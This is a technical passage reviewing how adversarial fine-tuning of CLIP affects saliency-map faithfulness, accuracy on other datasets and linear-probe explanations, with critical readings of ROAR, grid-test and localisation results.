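The retraining addresses the main weakness of deletion curves, which is that masked photographs are unfamiliar to the network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) recounts the argument that images with missing pixels are no longer out of distribution for a network trained on them, so a drop in its accuracy reflects lost information. Hooker and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data in which they knew which features were informative. They deliberately used a bad ranking that removed the uninformative features first, and accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

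Besides the Imagenette test, Gong and colleagues ran ROAR on CUB-200 and on Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects and animals. They trained three networks from different random initialisations for each measurement, and tested simple gradients and Grad-CAM maps from both zero-shot classification and linear probes. They report that accuracy fell faster on these sets too when the maps came from the tuned encoder, for both types of map. On Imagenette and CUB-200, accuracy also fell faster with AFT's zero-shot maps than with FARE's. They plot the results as curves and give no table of values to show how large the differences are.

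The two out-of-distribution datasets, Caltech-256 and CUB-200, partly overlap with ImageNet. Caltech-256 has classes for French horns, gas pumps and golf balls, as do ImageNet and its ten-class subset Imagenette. CUB-200 and ImageNet both have a class for indigo buntings, though most of CUB-200's species have no ImageNet class. Each curve pools all of a dataset's classes, so it doesn't show whether the improvement was as large for unfamiliar labels as for familiar ones. Caltech-256 mainly tests new photographs of familiar things, while CUB-200 tests new labels for birds, which are a familiar kind of object. Gong and colleagues did not run ROAR on medical images.

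### What a steeper curve establishes

The encoder that produced the maps affects $A_k$ only through the mask, so a steeper curve shows only that the removed pixels were informative for the new network. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same point when it says ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, in contrast to tests that measure one particular model. Outlines drawn around the birds by hand would probably also produce a steep curve, even though they don't explain any model.

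If the tuned CLIP recognised goldfinches by the thistles they sit on but its maps covered the birds, the maps would be unfaithful. They would still do well, because removing the birds would take away the new network's best evidence. A faithful map could also do badly. If CLIP relied entirely on a wing bar, the map would mark only the wing bar, and the new network could learn to use the bill instead. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

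The shape of a map also matters, whatever the map highlights. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) compared attribution methods with ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found Grad-CAM slightly ahead of its own method. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM benefited from its smoothness, and blurring the maps from the paper's own method closed the gap. Smoothness probably helps because a network can guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours but cannot fill in a large hole. With three other methods in the same experiment, up to 70% of the pixels could be removed before accuracy dropped at all.

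This is a serious problem for comparing CLIP before and after AFT. The original model's simple gradients are scattered, while the tuned model's are concentrated on objects, so some of the faster drop may come from removing pixels in clumps. Blurring the original model's maps to the same smoothness before running ROAR would have shown how much of the drop this explains.

ROAR can also err in the other direction, because the hole itself may reveal the class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted early on that the retrained network gets additional cues from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map traces a heron exactly, removing the heron leaves a heron-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) puts the matter in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The accuracy that the new network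 can reach depends on the mutual information $I(\tilde x;y)$ between the altered image and its class. A patch of constant colour is easy to spot, so the network can work out the mask from the altered image, and then

$$I(\tilde x;y)\;\ge\; I(m_k(x);y).$$

If the shape of the mask is enough to identify the class, accuracy can stay high no matter how many useful pixels are removed. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists several groups that found problems with filling the removed pixels with a fixed value, including Rong and colleagues, who proposed a variant called Remove-and-Debias (ROAD) in 2022. A fill that blends into the surrounding pixels would make the mask harder to recover.

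This leak does not explain AFT's result, because tidy, object-shaped maps should leak more class information than speckled ones, which would keep accuracy up and make the tuned model's curve less steep. The clumping of the removed pixels is a more worrying alternative explanation because it favours AFT.

Another limitation of CUB-200 is that it has only about 59 photographs per species, split between training and testing. If the new networks started from random weights, they probably learned little beyond crude cues such as overall colour. A steep curve would then show that the maps cover the coloured parts of the bird, but not whether CLIP distinguishes two sparrows by the bill.

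### What AFT costs in accuracy

We need the classifier's accuracy to know whether it is worth explaining. Gong and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy for ViT-L/14, but most of their map scores come from the smaller ViT-B/16. The table shows some of their results, in per cent, for the original model and for AFT with three perturbation limits. The average covers 13 datasets and excludes ImageNet.

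| Dataset | Original | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.90 | 75.92 | 74.60 | 70.88 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 83.30 | 84.47 | 85.03 | 84.73 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.59 | 60.42 | 59.58 | 56.91 |
| Cars | 77.94 | 74.23 | 70.15 | 63.36 |
| Flowers | 79.17 | 75.74 | 70.34 | 57.64 |
| Aircraft | 31.77 | 28.71 | 27.57 | 22.35 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.21 | 54.47 | 50.00 | 42.93 |
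| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.65 | 31.61 | 24.74 | 18.56 |
| PCAM (lymph-node tissue) | 52.00 | 52.70 | 50.02 | 50.02 |
| Average of 13 datasets | 72.95 | 70.11 | 67.06 | 60.99 |

At 4/255, the limit used for the main map results, average accuracy falls by 12 points. (The 13 individual figures for this setting average 61.22, so the reported 60.99 looks like a small error.) ImageNet loses only 4 points and Caltech-101 gains slightly, while flowers lose 22 and cars 15. EuroSAT sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land use, so guessing would get about 10% right, and the tuned model's accuracy is much closer to that than to the original 62.65%. The benchmark includes no fine-grained bird dataset such as CUB-200, so the results on flowers, cars and aircraft are the nearest guide to how well the bird project would work.

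The mildest setting, 1/255, does better than the 4/255 results suggest. Average accuracy across the thirteen datasets drops by only 2.84 points, and ImageNet accuracy rises by about one. Most of the average loss comes from EuroSAT, which drops by 31 points even at this setting, while the other twelve datasets lose about half a point on average. An acceptable average can therefore hide a large loss on the one task a user cares about. Gong and colleagues also show pictures in which the simple gradients are already much cleaner at 1/255. This setting may be a very good choice for photographs of ordinary objects, though they give no localisation scores for it that would confirm this.

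Smaller encoders probably lose more accuracy. FARE is a reasonable stand-in for AFT, since the two had nearly identical accuracy in Gong and colleagues' comparison. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, tuned a ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches than ViT-B/16, on ImageNet. With FARE, average accuracy over 15 datasets fell from 64.90% to 59.67% at 1/255 and to 37.95% at 4/255. Their training differed in some details, including a search of only three steps, but the 27-point loss at 4/255 is more than twice the larger model's. The ViT-B/16 that produced the main map results may well have lost more than the table above suggests.

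### Maps from a classifier that is guessing

PCAM is the only medical dataset in Gong and colleagues' accuracy results. The task is to decide whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour, and random guessing would be right half the time. CLIP scored 52.00% before AFT and 50.02% after AFT at 4/255. The drop was small because CLIP was already close to chance.

On a sample of 1,000 images, the model tuned at 4/255 scored 50.20% under attacks of both 2/255 and 4/255, whereas the original CLIP's accuracy fell towards zero under attack. Most likely, the tuned model gives almost every patch the same label, by a margin too large for small perturbations to overcome. If it guessed separately for each patch, an attacker who could flip its guesses would drive its accuracy towards zero too. Giving every patch the same label would therefore look like a large improvement in robust accuracy.

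Such a model can still produce tidy maps. A zero-shot map shows the gradient of one class score, but the decision depends on the difference between two:

$$s_1(x)-s_2(x)=(t_1-t_2)^{\top}f(x).$$

If the captions for "tumour" and "healthy tissue" have similar embeddings, their scores change together. At the edge of a cell nucleus, one score might have a gradient of 0.50 and the other 0.49. Both maps would then outline the nuclei, although the decision depends on the difference between the scores, which has a gradient of only 0.01 there. Each map could be entirely faithful to its own score without showing a pathologist why the model chose the diagnosis. A map of the difference would be more appropriate, though here that difference barely separates tumours from healthy tissue.

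The same problem affects EuroSAT and, to a lesser extent, flowers. As the user study showed, the tuned model can also produce a clean map for a class it did not choose, so a clean map does not indicate a correct answer. The embedding may still contain the relevant information when accuracy is at chance, because the captions may point in an unhelpful direction in the embedding space. In that case, a linear probe trained on labelled tissue could do better than the zero-shot classifier.

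### Why tuning on one dataset damages others

The AFT objective keeps the embeddings of ImageNet photographs close to their original positions. It places no such constraint on satellite images. A linear encoder $f(x)=Wx$ shows how training on the first can disturb the second. Let $e_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding of training image $x_i$, and let $\gamma$ be the step size. One gradient step on $x_i$ changes the embedding of another image $z$ by

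$$\Delta f(z)=-\gamma\,e_i\,(x_i^{\top}z).$$

The embedding of $z$ moves in proportion to how much $z$ overlaps with the training image. If a step moves a training image to a bad position, later steps can correct the error because that image is part of the loss, but nothing corrects the position of $z$. Any part of $z$ that overlaps with no training image keeps its old embedding, so the encoder combines new responses with old ones that no longer fit them. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues called this effect feature distortion and warned that it can make fine-tuned models underperform on out-of-distribution data.

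Adversarial training adds another source of damage. Its inputs are $x_i+\delta$, so it also changes the encoder's response to patterns that do not vary on their own in ImageNet photographs, and it makes the encoder less sensitive to them. Suppose that in ImageNet a coarse pattern of strength $a$ always comes with a fine texture of strength $0.2a$. The original encoder computes

$$0.5\times a+2.5\times 0.2a=a,$$

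and a tuned encoder that ignores the texture and gives the coarse pattern a weight of 1 also gets $a$. The two agree on every ImageNet photograph, so the pull towards the original embeddings is fully satisfied. But changing each input by $\epsilon$ can move the original result by $3\epsilon$ and the tuned one by only $\epsilon$, so AFT favours the tuned version. Now take satellite images of forest and cropland that have the same coarse pattern and differ by 0.2 in texture. The original encoder separates them by 0.5, and the tuned encoder cannot separate them at all.

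Nobody has shown that this is what happened with EuroSAT. The losses at 4/255 partly fit the idea, since the model lost 12 points on textures and fewer than 3 on sketches, which have hardly any texture. But it also lost 17 points on CIFAR-10, whose tiny photographs contain little fine detail, so a loss of texture cannot be the whole explanation.

There is better evidence that the choice of tuning data matters. Gong and colleagues applied image-only AFT to ViT-L/14 using COCO instead of ImageNet, with other settings unchanged. ImageNet accuracy was 56.76%, compared with 70.88% after tuning on ImageNet. COCO is also much smaller, which may account for some of the gap.

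Fine-tuning without adversarial images can do similar harm. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes results for a ViT-B/32 tuned on unaltered images from Tiny-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. It scored 47.10% on food and 46.43% on flowers. The same encoder without tuning scored 83.83% and 65.62% in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026). FARE, tuned on Tiny-ImageNet with adversarial images but no labels, scored 70.02% and 57.10%. FARE keeps the embeddings close to the originals, which seems to have protected the encoder more than the adversarial images harmed it.

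### Whether newer methods reduce the loss

Gong and colleagues suggest that more diverse tuning data would reduce the trade-off. Xing and colleagues tested a similar idea by tuning CLIP on a million captioned images from the web. They altered the images in each batch to make them harder to match to their captions, then trained the encoder to match them anyway, the same task as in CLIP's original training. Dong and colleagues kept ImageNet but aligned the altered images with class names at several levels of generality, such as fox, canine and carnivore. Zhang and colleagues replaced the single caption for each class with several descriptions written by a language model.

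The table gives average accuracy on unaltered images, in per cent. The rows average over different sets of 14 or 15 datasets, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| New method | Encoder and limit | Untuned CLIP | FARE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy | ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 64.90 | 59.67 | 62.14 |
| Class hierarchy | ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 64.90 | 37.95 | 38.75 |
| Web captions | ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 62.03 | 59.45 | 55.84 |
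| Generated descriptions | ViT-B/32, 1/255 | not given | 58.68 | 55.27 |
| Generated descriptions | ViT-L/14, 1/255 | not given | 61.89 | 63.12 |

The class hierarchy recovers almost half of the accuracy that FARE loses at 1/255, but only about 3% of it at 4/255. The other two methods are mainly designed for accuracy under attack, where they easily beat FARE, but with ViT-B/32 they keep less of CLIP's ordinary accuracy than FARE does. The generated descriptions keep more of it than FARE only on the larger encoder.

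The results with web captions give little support to the idea that diverse training data is enough to preserve accuracy. EuroSAT accuracy fell from 38.32% to 24.43%, lower than FARE's 28.74%. Xing and colleagues also tested ObjectNet, which shares classes with ImageNet but has very different photographs. Untuned CLIP scored 33.28% there, their model 22.36%, and an earlier method tuned on labelled ImageNet pictures 21.47%. Tuning on web data and tuning on ImageNet led to nearly the same loss, so adversarial training itself is probably responsible for much of it. A penalty for moving image embeddings away from their clean and original positions, added alone, raised average accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50%. AFT and FARE already include a similar term in their objectives, so they have less to gain from it.

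The evidence on medical images is still incomplete. Zhang and colleagues report 57.17% accuracy on PCAM with ViT-L/14, compared with 50.89% for FARE. Their result is better than guessing but far from clinically useful. Dong and colleagues applied their method to a medical version of CLIP and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that an image with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. On ChestXray14, AUC was 0.727 with their method and 0.687 with FARE, and on PadChest it was 0.637 and 0.615. They give no figures for the untuned medical model, so we can tell which method works better on X-rays but not how much either one reduces accuracy.

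## What a linear probe inherits from the encoder and what it adds

A clinic with labelled images would normally train a linear probe instead of relying on captions. The probe inherits any changes AFT made to the encoder, but its own weight vectors determine which of the encoder's sensitivities appear in the map.

### The gradient of a probe's score

Let $J(x)$ be the encoder's Jacobian at image $x$, a matrix of derivatives with one row for each coordinate of the embedding and one column for each pixel value. By the chain rule, the simple gradient of a probe's score is

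$$\nabla_x\big(w^{\top}f(x)+b\big)=J(x)^{\top}w .$$

Each row of $J$ is the gradient map of one embedding coordinate, and the probe's map is the sum of these rows, weighted by the probe's weights $w$. In zero-shot classification, the caption's embedding $t$ replaces $w$. A probe cannot highlight a pixel that no coordinate responds to, but it can strengthen or cancel the response to any other pixel.

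Gairola and colleagues note that several other kinds of map are weighted sums in the same way. Two examples are integrated gradients, which averages the gradient on the way from a baseline image to the real one, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards, dividing it among each layer's inputs. They infer that a probe's map directly reflects how interpretable the encoder is. The encoder supplies every component of the map, but their experiments show that the weights can change the result a great deal.

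AFT's objective uses only images. The argument that let Gong and colleagues drop the captions relies only on the caption's embedding having length one, so it also holds for any vector $w$ of length one, including a linear probe's weight vector scaled to that length. This extension to probes is an inference from their objective, not a result in their paper.

Suppose that tuning keeps the smoothed embedding $\bar f(x+\delta)$ within a distance $\lambda$ of the original $f_0(x)$ for every perturbation within the pixel limit $\epsilon$. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of $w^{\top}\bar f$ at $x$, and let $r$ be the gap between the new and the original score at $\delta=0$. To first order, the gap at $\delta$ is $r+\delta^{\top}g_w$, and its size is at most $\lambda$ for both $\delta$ and $-\delta$. Setting every $\delta_i$ to $\pm\epsilon$ to match the signs of $g_w$ gives

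$$|r|+\epsilon\,\|g_w\|_1\le\lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|g_w\|_1\le\frac{\lambda}{\epsilon}.$$

The limit is the same for every $w$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\epsilon=4/255$, the absolute derivatives over all pixel values add up to at most about 6.4, whether $w$ encodes plumage, thistles or randomly shuffled labels. We should therefore expect AFT to produce smaller gradients under a new probe whatever the probe has learned, which is why probes trained on random labels make a useful control.

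The bound applies only where training succeeded, and $\lambda$ could be much larger for X-rays than for ImageNet photographs. The weights of a real probe also don't have length one. If tuning halves the distance between the embeddings of two classes, the probe can double its weights to restore the gap between their scores, which also doubles its gradient. Software that displays saliency maps usually rescales each one to its own maximum, so shrinking the gradient evenly everywhere doesn't change the displayed map. A map looks cleaner only if the gradient becomes concentrated on fewer pixels. The AFT penalty encourages this, though not equally for every $w$.

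### Equal predictions with different maps

A three-pixel image is enough to show how much the probe can change. Let the first pixel belong to the object and the third to the background, and let the embedding have two coordinates, one for each of these pixels:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A probe with weights $(1,0)$ has the map $(1,0,0)$, and a probe with weights $(0,1)$ has the map $(0,0,1)$. The maps are equally clean because each marks a single pixel, but the first probe's score depends only on the object and the second's only on the background. A clean encoder therefore also gives clean maps to probes that use shortcuts, such as the background.

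These two maps are faithful to their scores, but a softmax classifier creates another difficulty because its probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a probe has weights $(1,0)$ for "goldfinch" and $(-1,0)$ for "siskin", and we add $(0,5)$ to both. For an image whose object pixel is 0.6 and background pixel is 0.8, the results are as follows.

| | Original weights | After adding (0, 5) |
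|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch score | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Siskin score | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| Probability of goldfinch | 77% | 77% |
| Map of the goldfinch score | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 5) |
| Map of goldfinch minus siskin | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |

The peak of the goldfinch map moves to the background and the object's energy share falls from 100% to 17%, yet every prediction stays the same. The same kind of shift can also make a map look more focused on the object than the prediction is. If the two classes have weights $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, the prediction depends entirely on the background, but adding $(5,0)$ to both gives the first class the map $(5,0,1)$, with 83% of its energy on the object. Gairola and colleagues used this kind of shift to build their two equivalent probes.

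Maps of score differences avoid the problem, because a vector $v$ added to both classes cancels:

$$J^{\top}\big[(w_1+v)-(w_2+v)\big]=J^{\top}(w_1-w_2).$$

With more than two classes, one can use the gradient of the log-probability,

$$\nabla_x\log p_c=J^{\top}\Big(w_c-\sum_k p_k w_k\Big),$$

which is also unaffected by $v$ because the probabilities add up to one. It gives the likeliest rival classes the most weight, which would suit the bird project, where the question is usually why the model chose one sparrow over a similar one. For the classifier that uses only the background, both versions correctly mark only the background.

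*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect in a full-sized network. It adds the same term to every class score of a VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The term depends strongly on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. This change badly distorts Grad-CAM maps of the raw scores, which should locate a soccer ball, but does not affect maps of the softmax outputs.

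### AFT's localisation scores with a probe

Gong and colleagues scored probe maps on the same outlined ImageNet photographs as the zero-shot maps. The table gives the results before and after AFT as percentages. Average precision measures how well the map's values rank object pixels above background pixels across all thresholds.

| Measure | Simple gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.75 → 65.79 | 33.29 → 33.59 |
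| Energy share | 32.62 → 51.20 | 36.28 → 37.02 |
| Pixel accuracy | 65.45 → 66.53 | 60.55 → 59.20 |
| Average precision | 35.22 → 56.52 | 38.85 → 40.33 |
| Mask overlap | 2.51 → 4.06 | 9.89 → 10.62 |

With a linear probe, simple gradients kept most of their improvement, gaining 38 points in the pointing game compared with 45 for zero-shot classification. This fits the bound above. Grad-CAM gained 23 points with captions but only 0.3 with a probe, and its pixel accuracy fell. The objects cover roughly a third of these pictures, so Grad-CAM's peak hit the object about as often as a random point would, both before and after tuning. The paper's summary that AFT improves most of the metrics is correct but does not show this failure.

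It isn't clear why Grad-CAM fails here. One reason may be that AFT limits how strongly the embedding responds to pixels but doesn't directly limit the derivative Grad-CAM uses, which is that of the score with respect to a late layer's activations. A vector shared by all the class weights could also distort Grad-CAM maps more than simple gradient maps. If the vector makes a region's total negative, Grad-CAM sets it to zero, so the region disappears from the map, while a simple gradient map keeps the absolute value. Grad-CAM maps of score differences would show whether the shared vector contributes to the failure.

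The photographs come from the same collection as the tuning data, so this experiment tests a new classifier on familiar images. Gong and colleagues ran ROAR, which measures label information rather than location, on probe maps for CUB-200 and Caltech-256. They never scored localisation on new images with a new probe, the combination that both the bird project and the clinic need.

A smaller experiment used a probe to check whether the tuned encoder treats related classes alike. Gong and colleagues sorted the ImageNet classes into 66 categories and measured the entropy of the probe's output over the classes in the correct category. Entropy is higher when the probe spreads its probability more evenly among those classes. They count the rise from 2.06 to 2.09 as a gain in interpretability, but the change is too small to be strong evidence.

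Gong and colleagues also put the tuned encoder into the chat model LLaVA and asked it to name the object in 144 Imagenette pictures. They combined the attention of LLaVA's language model with the encoder's to get a map for each word fragment of the answer. When the best fragment was used for each picture, the hit rate was 5.56% (8 pictures) with the original encoder and 7.64% (11 pictures) with the tuned one. A FARE-tuned encoder matched the original. A gain of three pictures is far too small to support a claim of transfer. All these rates are well below chance, since objects seem to cover about 30% of the pictures. Gong and colleagues attribute the low scores to a known fault of vision transformers, which often produce very large values for uninformative background patches, and they acknowledge that AFT does not fully correct it.

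### How the probe's loss changes the maps

Gairola and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and varied only the training of the probe. Their main experiments used ResNet-50 encoders pretrained in five ways: with ImageNet labels, with CLIP's captions, and with MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO, which learn from images without labels. On each encoder they trained one ImageNet probe with ordinary cross-entropy (CE) and another with binary cross-entropy (BCE). For an image of class $y$ with scores $s_k$, the losses are

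$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad L_{\mathrm{BCE}}=-\log\sigma(s_y)-\sum_{k\ne y}\log\big(1-\sigma(s_k)\big),$$

where $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. BCE treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it is sensitive to shifts that CE cannot detect. In the goldfinch example, adding $(0,5)$ leaves the CE loss at 0.26 but raises the BCE loss from 0.87 to 3.44, because a siskin score of 3.4 now counts as a confident wrong answer.

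Their main measure was the grid test, which shows a different class in each tile and measures the share of positive saliency that falls in the correct one. A saliency map spread evenly over a two-by-two grid, the size in the paper's illustrations, would score 25%. The table gives some of the results as percentages. CGW1 traces a score back through a transformer's attention layers, and a B-cos network is designed so that its own computation can be used as a saliency map.

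| Encoder | Map | CE probe | BCE probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CLIP | LRP | 19 | 51 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | LRP | 50 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | LRP | 48 | 66 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | LRP | 52 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, labels | LRP | 9 | 32 |
| ResNet-50, labels | Grad-CAM | 16 | 42 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, labels | B-cos | 15 | 87 |
| ViT-B/16, labels | CGW1 | 34 | 50 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | CGW1 | 31 | 43 |

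Accuracy hardly changed, going from 75.5% to 75.6% for the ResNet-50 trained with labels and from 71.2% to 70.6% for DINO. The encoder was identical in each pair, so it cannot account for the better maps. DINO's gain of 40 points is about as large as AFT's gain for simple gradients under a probe, although the metrics differ. Anyone comparing two encoders through their probes therefore has to train both probes exactly the same way, and should check that the result holds under more than one loss.

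The paper hypothesizes that the shift is why CE does worse. But common training choices may leave less freedom than the constructed examples suggest. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on squared weights, which selects the version whose class vectors average to zero. In the goldfinch example, this penalty would remove the added $(0,5)$. Another difference between the losses could matter as much. BCE pushes the scores of wrong classes below zero, which encourages negative weights on other classes' features, whereas CE only needs the right class to score highest. Negative weights remove the other tiles from the positive saliency that the grid test counts. Subtracting the average class vector from a CE probe and scoring its maps again would help separate the two explanations.

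The improvement has exceptions among the kinds of map used to evaluate AFT. On ordinary ResNet-50 encoders, neither Grad-CAM nor input × gradient, which multiplies the simple gradient by the pixel values, improved consistently. With BCE, Grad-CAM maps became more diffuse for MoCo v2 and BYOL but more compact for DINO. In the deletion test, BCE probes on ordinary encoders gave more stable predictions with LRP maps, but results for other methods were mixed.

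Transformers gained less. As the paper describes it, attention rollout multiplies the encoder's attention matrices together and doesn't use the probe. Its maps should therefore be identical for both probes, but its grid scores rose by 0.4 to 4.8 points. Something else must differ between the two evaluations, perhaps the images chosen for the grids. That difference could also explain the gains of 0.7 to 5.3 points for CausalX, another method for transformers. The CGW1 gains of 12 and 16 points are more convincing.

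On single ImageNet photographs, the choice of loss mattered much less for transformers. With CGW1 and the label-trained ViT-B/16, BCE raised the share of saliency inside the object's box from 71.0% to 72.1% over boxes of all sizes, and from 26.4% to 28.2% for boxes covering less than a quarter of the image. BCE seems to help mainly when the image contains objects of other classes that the map should exclude, as in a chest X-ray with several abnormalities.

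BCE also doesn't remove shortcuts. If thistles predict goldfinches in the training data, a yes-or-no classifier for goldfinches can still use the thistles. A more class-specific map would then mark the thistles more clearly, which helps the person checking the classifier.

### Probes with several layers

A linear probe can only use features that a weighted sum can separate. Gairola and colleagues therefore also trained probes with two and three layers on the frozen encoders. The gradient is then $J^{\top}\nabla h(f(x))$, where $h$ maps the embedding to the probe's score. The vector $\nabla h(f(x))$ replaces the linear probe's fixed weight vector and varies from image to image.

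Some of these probes use B-cos layers. With the usual setting, such a layer multiplies each ordinary output $w^{\top}a$ by the absolute cosine of the angle between its input $a$ and its weight vector $w$. The output is unchanged when the input points the same way as the weights and halved when the angle between them is 60 degrees. Training therefore tends to produce weights that resemble the inputs the layer responds to.

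On ordinary ResNet-50 encoders, replacing a linear probe with three B-cos layers raised DINO's accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the grid score of its integrated gradients from 70% to 89%. For MoCo v2, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 71.3% and the grid score from 69% to 83%. BYOL's accuracy rose by nearly three points, but its grid score rose only from 83% to 85%. Using ordinary layers instead also raised accuracy, but often lowered the grid score on ImageNet.

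Here the classifiers' predictions changed noticeably, so the maps may reflect a real change in what the classifiers use. Gairola and colleagues think the deeper probes rely less on the background. The maps and the higher accuracy make this plausible, but testing it would require changing the background and measuring the scores.

They repeated the comparison of probe depths on two datasets of everyday photographs with several objects per picture, VOC 2007 (20 classes) and COCO 2014 (80 classes). They trained all the probes with BCE, which is standard for such data. Deeper probes generally improved both classification and the share of saliency inside the labelled boxes, though Grad-CAM results were again inconsistent. Ordinary layers also helped here, which they had not done on ImageNet. For the self-supervised encoders, which learned from ImageNet, these results combine new images, new probes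 and localisation scores. They show that a good choice of probe can carry over to another dataset, but not that a cleaner encoder does.

### A separate classifier for drawing the maps

A user who already has a softmax classifier may want to keep its predictions unchanged. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) keeps the original classifier and trains a second one on the same frozen encoder, using a form of BCE that gives more weight to the correct class. The second classifier produces the map for whichever label the original predicts. The method also sets negative weights in the map to zero.

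They tested this on CUB-200 and Stanford Cars by multiplying each image by its map and measuring the average percentage drop in the model's confidence. For ResNet-50 with CAM, the simpler predecessor of Grad-CAM, the drop fell from 44.17% to 13.86% on birds and from 48.86% to 3.77% on cars. Several other results worsened. With VGG-16, an older network, CAM's drop on cars rose from 31.45% to 43.58%, and two other methods did worse on birds. In their discussion, they mention only the two worse results on birds and call them minor.

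Maps that cover more of the image tend to score better on this measure, because a map with high values everywhere would leave the picture almost intact. Oh and Noh report that their maps extend over the whole object instead of just its most distinctive part, so some of the improvement may come from larger coverage.

The ImageNet localization rate is the share of images in which a box drawn around the highlighted region overlaps the true box well enough. For ResNet-50, the rate rose from the original classifier's 60.80% to 62.68% with CAM but fell from 55.28% to 53.61% with Grad-CAM. The CAM rate was only 50.22% when negative weights were kept, so the gain depends on removing them. The comparison would be fairer if they were also removed from the original classifier. The loss weighting matters even more. For VGG-16 with Grad-CAM, the rate was 59.43% with extra weight on the correct class and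 12.45% without it.

A deeper problem is that the map explains a classifier that did not make the decision. In the three-pixel example, if the softmax classifier used the background and the second classifier used the object, the user would see a map of the object beside a label chosen from the background. A difference map of the original classifier removes the arbitrary shift without this risk and needs no further training.

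### Captions as an earlier stage of training

The encoder's earlier training can also have an effect on the maps that persists after later training for classification. Kibria and Lafond started from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained one copy to classify the birds in CUB-200 and another to help a mostly frozen language model, GPT-2, describe the birds, using captions that mention neither the species nor the background. They then trained both copies to classify the birds, with the same settings. This second stage also changed the encoder and used a multi-layer classifier, so the experiment doesn't test linear probes.

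The table shows how maps based on attention and gradients change from the classification-trained copy to the caption-trained one. Part emphasis is the average saliency around labelled parts such as the beak, divided by the average over the rest of the bird. The Oxford-IIIT Pet photographs, which show cat and dog breeds, have no part labels.

| Measure | CUB-200 | Oxford-IIIT Pet |
|---|---|---|
| Share of saliency on background | 0.685 → 0.614 | 0.528 → 0.479 |
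| Part emphasis | 1.134 → 1.225 | – |
| Deletion area, most salient first | 0.176 → 0.133 | 0.375 → 0.312 |
| Deletion area, least salient first | 0.772 → 0.705 | 0.774 → 0.757 |

Caption training moved saliency from the background to the animal and, where parts were labelled, towards those parts. Background saliency also fell with a larger encoder. Part emphasis is more informative for fine-grained recognition, because highlighting the whole bird doesn't increase it. The shift was modest, and 61% of the saliency on CUB-200 still lay outside the bird. Accuracy was about one point lower with caption training on both datasets.

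Kibria and Lafond take the smaller area for most-salient-first deletion as a sign of better faithfulness. But the caption-trained model also lost confidence faster when they masked the least salient patches first, so it may just be more sensitive to masking. The gap between the two areas, which measures how much the order matters, narrowed from 0.595 to 0.572 on CUB-200 and widened from 0.400 to 0.445 on the pets, so faithfulness improved clearly only on the pets. The paper's extremely small p-values come from pooling thousands of test images over only three training runs per method, so they overstate the certainty of the training method's effect.

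The benefit of captions carried over to a different task. Because both stages used the same collection of images, the experiment did not test whether the benefit also carries over to different images.

### Maps that explain a different score

Some maps published for probe tasks explain a different score from the probe's. In *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision–Language Learning*, Bappy, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP-like model on nine kinds of medical image and tested it with captions and with linear probes. They state that the maps for their linear-probe examples show the gradient of the similarity between image and caption ($J^{\top}t$ in the notation above), not of the probe's class score ($J^{\top}w$). They also state that these maps do not measure localisation.

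A linear probe can differ greatly from a classifier that uses captions. On ColorFundus10, a set of retinal photographs, Bappy and colleagues report a balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) of 0.460 with captions and 0.712 with a probe. The probe uses information that the captions miss, and a map computed from a caption may not show that information. In the three-pixel example, a caption embedding of $(1,0)$ would produce a clean map of the object even if the probe had weights $(0,1)$ and used only the background.

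## Converting a whole encoder once: B-cosification and ALOE

Explaining a linear probe on an ordinary encoder requires choosing a method to map how each pixel contributes to the probe's score, and the resulting map may describe a different score. B-cos networks need no separate method because each score they compute splits into contributions from the pixels, as does the score of any linear probe on top. Training a large B-cos encoder from scratch is too expensive for most users, so researchers have developed ways to convert existing encoders.

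### Why the contributions add up to the score

Gairola and colleagues used B-cos layers in some of their deeper probes. In full, such a layer computes the following from its input $a$ and weight vector $w$:

$$\text{B-cos}(a;w)=|\cos(a,w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w^{\top}a=w(a)^{\top}a,\qquad \hat w=\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

With $B=1$ the cosine factor disappears. The usual setting is $B=2$, which pushes the weights to line up with their inputs.

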